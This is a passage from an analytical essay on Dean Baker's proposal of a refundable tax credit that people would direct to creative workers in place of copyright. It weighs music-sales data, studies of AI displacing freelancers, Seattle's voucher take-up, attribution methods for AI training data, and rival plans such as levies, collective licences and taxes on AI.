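When Baker wrote, recorded music sales had already passed their 1999 level before adjusting for inflation. He must have known this, because the same essay says that $35 billion would be more than twice what Americans pay for recorded music. His figures make more sense if they are adjusted for inflation. The American economy grew by about 60 percent in real terms between 1999 and 2022, so a halving of real sales would mean a fall of 69 percent relative to GDP. But real sales had fallen by about 38 percent, and sales as a share of GDP by about 60 percent. Baker was right that sales had fallen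 a lot, but he overstated the decline and left out the recovery.

He also blamed file sharing for the whole drop in music sales. But sales in 1999 were unusually high, partly because people were buying albums on CD that they already owned on vinyl. Online stores later let people buy one song for about a dollar instead of a whole album.

Music sales more than doubled between 2014 and 2024, mainly because of paid streaming. Streaming services pay for music because copyright law requires it, so the recovery is evidence against the "life support" claim. Baker could reply that the industry's share of national income is still much smaller than it was in 1999.

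His prediction about AI has not come true so far. Sales rose in 2023 and 2024, and their share of GDP held steady. Sales might have risen faster without AI, but they have not collapsed as they did after 1999.

The recovery from file sharing may still be a poor guide to how AI will affect copyright income. File sharing gave people free copies of songs they would otherwise have bought. Copyright owners could sue the file-sharing services, and licensed streaming eventually gave listeners a more convenient option. An AI program can make a new song that copies nothing, so copyright owners have no similar way to win back listeners who switch to AI-made music, unless courts accept the market-dilution theory.

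### Who loses the money?

Musicians can also lose income while total sales stay the same. Many streaming services put subscription money into a pool and divide it according to what people play. If AI-made songs come to make up 5 percent of plays and earn the usual rate, everyone else gets 5 percent less from the same pool. This happens whether or not the AI-made songs have copyright, since the service can pay whoever uploaded them under its own contract.

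The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all new music delivered to it. These tracks accounted for only about 0.5 percent of plays, and Deezer judged that up to 70 percent of those plays were fraudulent, with software playing the songs to collect royalties.

CISAC, which represents societies like ASCAP around the world, published a much gloomier forecast in December 2024. According to a study it commissioned, 24 percent of music creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028. CISAC's members collect royalties, so they have a financial stake in the issue.

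Freelance job posts provide better evidence of actual losses. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) studied posts on a large online freelancing platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They compared writing and programming jobs, which ChatGPT could partly do, with jobs it was less able to do. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and programming jobs had fallen 21 percent relative to the others. Posts for image work fell 17 percent after image generators appeared.

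The effect on earnings looks smaller. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, made a similar comparison among freelancers on Upwork. Monthly earnings in writing-related work fell by about 5 percent after ChatGPT's release, and image generators cut the earnings of designers and illustrators by about 9 percent. These are early effects of models much weaker than those of late 2026. Both studies also miss people who found work elsewhere. In addition, online platforms handle short, simple jobs that are easier to automate than a novel or a film score.

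Most of these freelancers were not losing copyright income. A copywriter usually gets a fee and hands over the rights, so stronger copyright would do little for her when a client switches to a chatbot. This supports Baker's view that copyright is a poor way to protect creative workers from AI, but it also means his prediction about recorded music leaves out much of the harm to them.

For people who do live on copyright, the harm depends on how far their income falls. The musician in the earlier example earned $500 from a song that cost $300 to record. If AI competition cuts that income to $350, she is worse off, but she loses only rent and would still record the song. If it falls to $250, she loses part of her pay and has no financial reason to record the next one. Most songwriters earn so little from royalties that they have hardly any rent to lose. The largest rents go to stars and to companies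 that own old catalogues, and losing those rents would not undo work already made.

A fall in a film studio's copyright income can still cut directors' pay. The studio owns the film, but directors receive residuals, which are further payments when a film is shown again or sold. The Trichordist's *Christopher Nolan, Human Made Human Paid* (2026), a post on an artists' rights blog, reports that Nolan, as president of the Directors Guild of America, wants the guild to hold studios to account for protecting their copyrights against AI.

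Studios' interests differ from directors' when AI lowers the cost of making the next film. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that the deeper conflict over generative AI "pits the content owners against their own workers and suppliers". Tang (2025) argues more broadly in *Intellectual Property Law as Labor Policy* that intellectual property law has helped transfer work from creative labourers to dominant firms. If they are right, an owner's copyright income could stay steady while the people who used to do the work lose their pay, and the RIAA's sales figures would not show that loss.

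Goldstein and Salib would help displaced artists through a universal basic income or something like it, because customer service workers are also losing work to AI and have no copyrights to protect them. In *AI, Guaranteed Income, and the "Which Way Is Up?" Problem* (2024), Baker wrote that a guaranteed income was a good idea in the abstract but that he would put child care, housing and health care first. He would probably object more strongly to relying on it for artists, because a basic income pays people whether or not they make anything, and he wants to pay artists for the work they do.

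## Could a tax credit pay creative workers better than copyright?

Baker proposes giving every adult in the United States a tax credit of $100 to $200 a year to pass on to creative workers. The credit would be refundable, so people who owe no income tax could use it too. Workers who accepted the money would give up copyright, and anyone, including companies that train AI, could copy their work.

A jazz pianist who wanted the money would register with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), or a new agency, and say what she does. The agency would check that she plays the piano, much as the IRS checks that a group claiming tax exemption as a church is one, but it would not judge how well she plays. Suppose 600 people enter her registration number on their tax forms and give her $100 each. She receives $60,000, and her recordings go into the public domain. She can still charge for concerts. People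 who don't want to choose individual artists can give to an intermediary, such as a group that supports mystery writers.

If the pianist leaves the scheme, she has to wait about five years before she can copyright new work. Baker wants to stop musicians from building a reputation with public money and then charging for their songs. In the April 2023 essay for CEPR, he called the rule "effectively self-enforcing", because a public register would list everyone who took the money. Anyone she sued for copying could point to her name on the register and win. But most disputes over online copying never reach court. She could still send a DMCA takedown notice, and a platform that didn't check the register would probably remove the post.

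The design has changed little in twenty years. Baker set the voucher at about $100 in 2003, or $166 in 2023 prices, so the newer range of $100 to $200 roughly keeps up with inflation. *Rigged* added a minimum of $3,000 for individuals and $10,000 for organisations, below which they would collect nothing. Baker has sometimes given the waiting period as three to five years, for example on Cato Unbound in 2008. In the March 2023 CounterPunch essay, he also suggested matching money, with the government adding $100 or $200 when someone gives $100 of their own. Matching would favour people with money to spare, and Baker criticises the tax deduction for charitable gifts for the same reason.

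Copyright would continue alongside the credit, but without statutory damages, and Baker expects many established stars to stay with copyright. A novelist who earns $20,000 a year in royalties would need more than 200 supporters at $100 each to gain by switching. She would also lose royalties from abroad, where readers would have no credit to give her. Songwriters who get less than $100 a year from ASCAP have little to lose, but many could not find the 30 supporters needed to reach the minimum.

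### How much money would it raise?

Baker assumed in 2023 that 70 percent of about 250 million adults would use the credit. Seattle has tested a similar idea in local elections since 2017, sending residents four $25 vouchers that they can give to candidates for city office. According to the Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *Democracy Voucher Program 2025 Annual Report*, the city mailed just over 517,000 packets that year, and 45,773 residents, or about 9 percent, returned vouchers. Bolts' *Seattle Renews Its Unique Approach to Public Campaign Financing* puts the share at 4.7 percent in 2023.

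| Share of adults taking part | Total at $100 each | Total at $200 each | Incomes of $50,000 that the $100 credit would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (Baker in 2016) | $22.5 billion | $45 billion | 450,000 |
| 70% (Baker in 2023) | $17.5 billion | $35 billion | 350,000 |
| 9% (Seattle in 2025) | $2.3 billion | $4.5 billion | 45,000 |
| 4.7% (Seattle in 2023) | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion | 23,500 |

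In CEPR's *The Problem for Musicians and Writers Is the Internet Not Monopolistic Corporations*, Baker calculated that Spotify's entire revenue of $7 billion would pay only 140,000 people $50,000 each. He concluded that creative workers need more money in total, and that fighting over Spotify's share would not help much. His credit would pay more than twice as many people at 70 percent take-up, but only about a third as many at Seattle's rate.

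Seattle's vouchers are a pessimistic guide, partly because candidates who accept them also accept spending caps, which the public radio station KNKX (2025) reports keep the return rate from going much above 10 percent. Residents can also give only to candidates for a few offices, whereas nearly everyone likes some kind of music. Only 1.7 percent of adults donated to a city campaign before the vouchers, so free money did bring in many new givers. But campaigns worked hard to get the vouchers and collected 42 percent of them on their own forms. Baker offered no evidence for his 70 percent figure beyond the fact that the money is free.

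He also left out running costs. Seattle spent $1.9 million in 2025 to distribute $3.7 million to candidates, or 52 cents per dollar. ASCAP, by comparison, keeps 10 percent of the royalties it collects. Much of Seattle's cost is staff and postage, and a national scheme run through tax returns would spread such costs over far more money.

In a later post for CEPR, Baker suggested that the government fix the total at $25 billion, so that artists would get the full amount even if few people took part. If only 25 million people did, each would direct $1,000, and a tenth of the adult population would decide where all the money went. Larger credits would also weaken the $3,000 minimum, since three people could meet it together.

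Baker has claimed since 2003 that the tax credit would bring creative workers far more than copyright does, but his estimates leave this uncertain. In 2016 he estimated that free material would save consumers about $72 billion a year and that the credit would raise $22 billion. The creative industries would lose the $72 billion, so creative workers would come out ahead only if they had been receiving less than about 30 percent of it. They may well have been receiving less, because much spending on newspapers and cable television pays for printing and distribution. The credit would very likely spread income more evenly than copyright does, but Baker has not shown that it would raise the total.

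### What the credit would mean for AI

An AI developer could train on the pianist's recordings without asking her, paying her or waiting for a judge to rule on fair use. Baker saw "no issue of compensation", because the public would already have paid her. A two-person company would have the same access to the recordings as Google.

The effect would be small for years because the credit would free only new work by people who join. The books, songs and articles already in training data would stay under copyright, many of them for the rest of the century. A developer who wanted to train a model on novels from the 1990s would still need a licence or a favourable ruling. Copyright could also limit the use of new recordings. If the pianist plays another songwriter's copyrighted tune, her performance is free to copy but the tune isn't. Baker acknowledged that a vast amount of copyrighted material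 would remain, but he did not discuss what that means for training.

Some ways of crediting sources in AI-made works would be as easy to program as Baker thought. According to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), the technically simplest option is a public list of everyone whose work is in the training data. A chatbot that searches the web can also cite the pages it fetches. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) covers a similar method for music, in which the system records the music it used for a particular song.

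Tracing a new song back to what a model learned in training is much harder. One common method estimates how much each training song influenced the new one. Training on a song shifts the model's internal numbers slightly. Researchers calculate the direction of that shift and the direction that would make the new song more likely, and give the training song a high score if the two match. Other methods look for training songs that sound like the new one, but resemblance doesn't prove that the model learned from them.

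These attribution scores are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer for a commercial music model. *TrueMuse* (2026) trained three existing music models further on selected songs, then tested whether attribution methods could find those songs. Results varied by setting. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. *DataDignity* (2026) treats a high-ranking document as evidence for a person to examine, not as proof that the document caused the output.

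Basing payment on the scores gives developers a reason to distort them. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) considers a scheme for text models in which an outside party scores the training examples and payment is split equally among the highest-scoring ones. The developer wants authors to score low, and the paper argues that ordinary choices about how to adjust a model after its main training can mislead the scorer, even when the developer does not know the scoring method.

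Baker's acknowledgements would involve no payment, so if one were wrong, the pianist would lose some recognition but no income. His proposal therefore depends much less on accurate tracing than any plan to pay royalties for each output. Developers may also get better at tracing by building attribution into the model. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) presents a system called PRISM that links each predicted word to patterns stored during training, but it does not yet connect those patterns to whole documents. For now, adding a reference list like a scholar's is far from easy for a programmer.

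### Control, popularity and fraud

Baker expected musicians to object that a racist politician could play their songs at a rally. He answered that many musicians have already signed away their rights, and that comedy writers have no such control because "jokes can't be copyrighted". His claim about jokes is wrong, because copyright can cover a joke's wording, though not the idea behind it. In 2017, a federal judge in San Diego let a comedy writer take the talk-show host Conan O'Brien to trial over several jokes, but ruled that copyright protected them only against nearly identical copying. The two sides settled in 2019.

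His comparison with pacifist physicists, whose discoveries helped to build the atomic bomb, is no better. Copyright has never covered discoveries, and the physicists' lack of control over their work is not a reason for musicians to give up control over theirs. A stronger answer is that the scheme lets a songwriter who cares about control refuse the credit and keep copyright.

A writer for the Mises Institute complained that taxpayers would have to fund the scheme, willing or not. Baker replies to such complaints by pointing to the charitable deduction. When a billionaire gives $100 million to a church, taxpayers cover about $37 million of it through his lower tax bill and have no say in it. An artist would need the support of hundreds of thousands of people to collect $37 million through the credit.

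The credit would probably become a popularity contest, since artists would have to advertise for supporters, and each would have to spend more as others did. Baker's published critics seem not to have raised this problem. Copyright income is also very unequal, and the credit at least gives a rich fan no more influence than a poor one. Baker could limit the problem by capping what one artist may receive, but his essays do not propose a cap.

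The $3,000 minimum is meant to stop people from swapping credits. Thirty people with $100 credits have just enough between them for one to qualify. That person could still pretend to be a poet and return $90 to each of the others, but this is a lot of work for a small reward. In *Rigged*, Baker compared the risk with that of a bogus charity. A rich donor who gives $1 million to a bogus charity can cost the government $396,000. Baker wrote that it would take 40,000 people with $100 credits to steal as much, but the correct number is 3,960. Organising that many people is still difficult, but a broker who bought credits for cash could manage it.

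Generative AI weakens the check on registration. The IRS would verify only that people do the work they claim to do, and a fraudster can now produce an album in an afternoon. Baker has also not addressed whether an honest user who types prompts counts as a creative worker. His 2003 paper required an activity "which would in principle be eligible for copyright protection". Under the human authorship requirement, prompting alone would fail that test, while editing and arranging AI-made material could pass. The IRS would then have to judge how much of a song a human made. Baker wanted broad boundaries because he did not trust the IRS to make similar judgments, such as when interactive art becomes a video game.

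### Vouchers for news

Baker has promoted a version of the credit for journalism since at least 2010, when he presented it at a Federal Communications Commission workshop. In *New Strategies for Supporting Public and Noncommercial Media*, Baker (2010) proposed $100 a year for each taxpayer and credited his brother Randy with helping to develop the idea. On 28 November 2026, he proposed the credit again, at $100 to $200, as a way to build media that could challenge outlets owned by billionaires.

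A bill in Washington, D.C., comes closest to the idea. Council members Janeese Lewis George and Brianne Nadeau introduced it in October 2023 and again in July 2025. Baker endorsed it the week it was first introduced, in CEPR's *Fighting Billionaires’ Control of the Media, Individual News Vouchers* (2023). Lewis George explains in The 51st's *D.C. must invest in local news* that each registered voter would get five coupons to give to local news outlets, which would share about $11.6 million according to how many they received. If 100,000 people took part, each would direct about $116. The 2023 version required an outlet to collect at least 250 coupons, according to The Washington Times (2023). This is a better safeguard than Baker's $3,000 because it still works when few people take part and each coupon is worth more.

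The bill requires outlets to make their local news free to residents, but its sponsor's summary mentions no loss of copyright, so an AI company would be in the same legal position as before. The council has not voted on the bill. FastDemocracy's *Local News Funding Act of 2025* (2025) lists the last action as a referral to committee on 3 March 2026. The bill's prospects may improve now that voters have elected Lewis George mayor, as Associated Press' *Janeese Lewis George is Washington's next mayor* (2026) reports.

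States have preferred to subsidise employers. California's Community NEWS Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, gives news organisations $20,000 a year for each of their first five local journalists and $15,000 for each one after that. In *California's Community NEWS Act (AB 2222)* (2026), Rebuild Local News expects the law to provide more than $200 million over five years, funded by ending a tax deduction for executive pay above $1 million. Illinois, New York and New Mexico have similar programmes. Baker called the California law a modest step in the right direction. But it doesn't test either of the features that set his proposal apart, because readers don't choose who gets the money and the outlets keep their copyrights.

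### Levies, licences and a tax on AI

Other proposals would make AI companies pay. In *Consent and Compensation*, Pasquale and Sun (2024) propose charging AI providers a levy and distributing it to the owners of works the providers use without a licence. Owners who documented infringement could instead have their works removed. The levy would reach people who created works long before Baker's credit existed, but much of the money would go to publishers and record companies because, as Pasquale and Sun acknowledge, many creators have transferred their copyrights.

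Under collective licensing, a society like ASCAP would sell developers permission to use all its members' works and divide the fees. Slater (2025), in *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers*, argues that individual artists would get almost nothing. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on more than 2 billion images, and its developer was worth about $1 billion. Giving artists the whole company would have paid them a single payment of about 50 cents an image. Slater used to work on Google's public policy team, but the arithmetic is sound for images. It is less persuasive for books, because the same $1 billion spread over the 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement would come to about $2,000 each.

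The society would also need a rule for dividing the money. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) concludes that AI music platforms do best paying royalties when they can trace a creator's influence precisely and a fixed fee when they can't. Tracing is unreliable, so fixed fees look more practical.

In *The idiot’s case for taxing AI to subsidize human journalists and scientists*, Matt Pearce (2026) of Rebuild Local News proposes taxing AI use, licences or the energy that data centres consume, which would require no tracing. The government would spend the proceeds on employment tax credits and other support for human knowledge work. Like Doctorow, who relies on the bargaining power of unions, Pearce is more concerned with jobs than with royalties.

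| Proposal | Who pays | Who gets the money | Does payment depend on whose works a model used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's tax credit | Taxpayers | Creative workers whom individuals choose | No |
| Levy on AI providers | AI companies | Copyright owners | Yes |
| Collective licence | AI companies | Members of the licensing society | Usually |
| Pearce's AI tax | AI companies or their customers | Employers of knowledge workers | No |

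An employment subsidy would do little for a novelist or songwriter who works alone, so Baker's credit would suit them better. The two plans could work together, with the tax on AI paying for the credit. Baker does not say in his 2023 essays how he would fund it, and AI companies would benefit from the free training data. But a tax on AI use would raise its price and discourage some people from using it, which is the kind of loss Baker wants to avoid with songs. By his reasoning, a tax on the companies' profits would do less harm.
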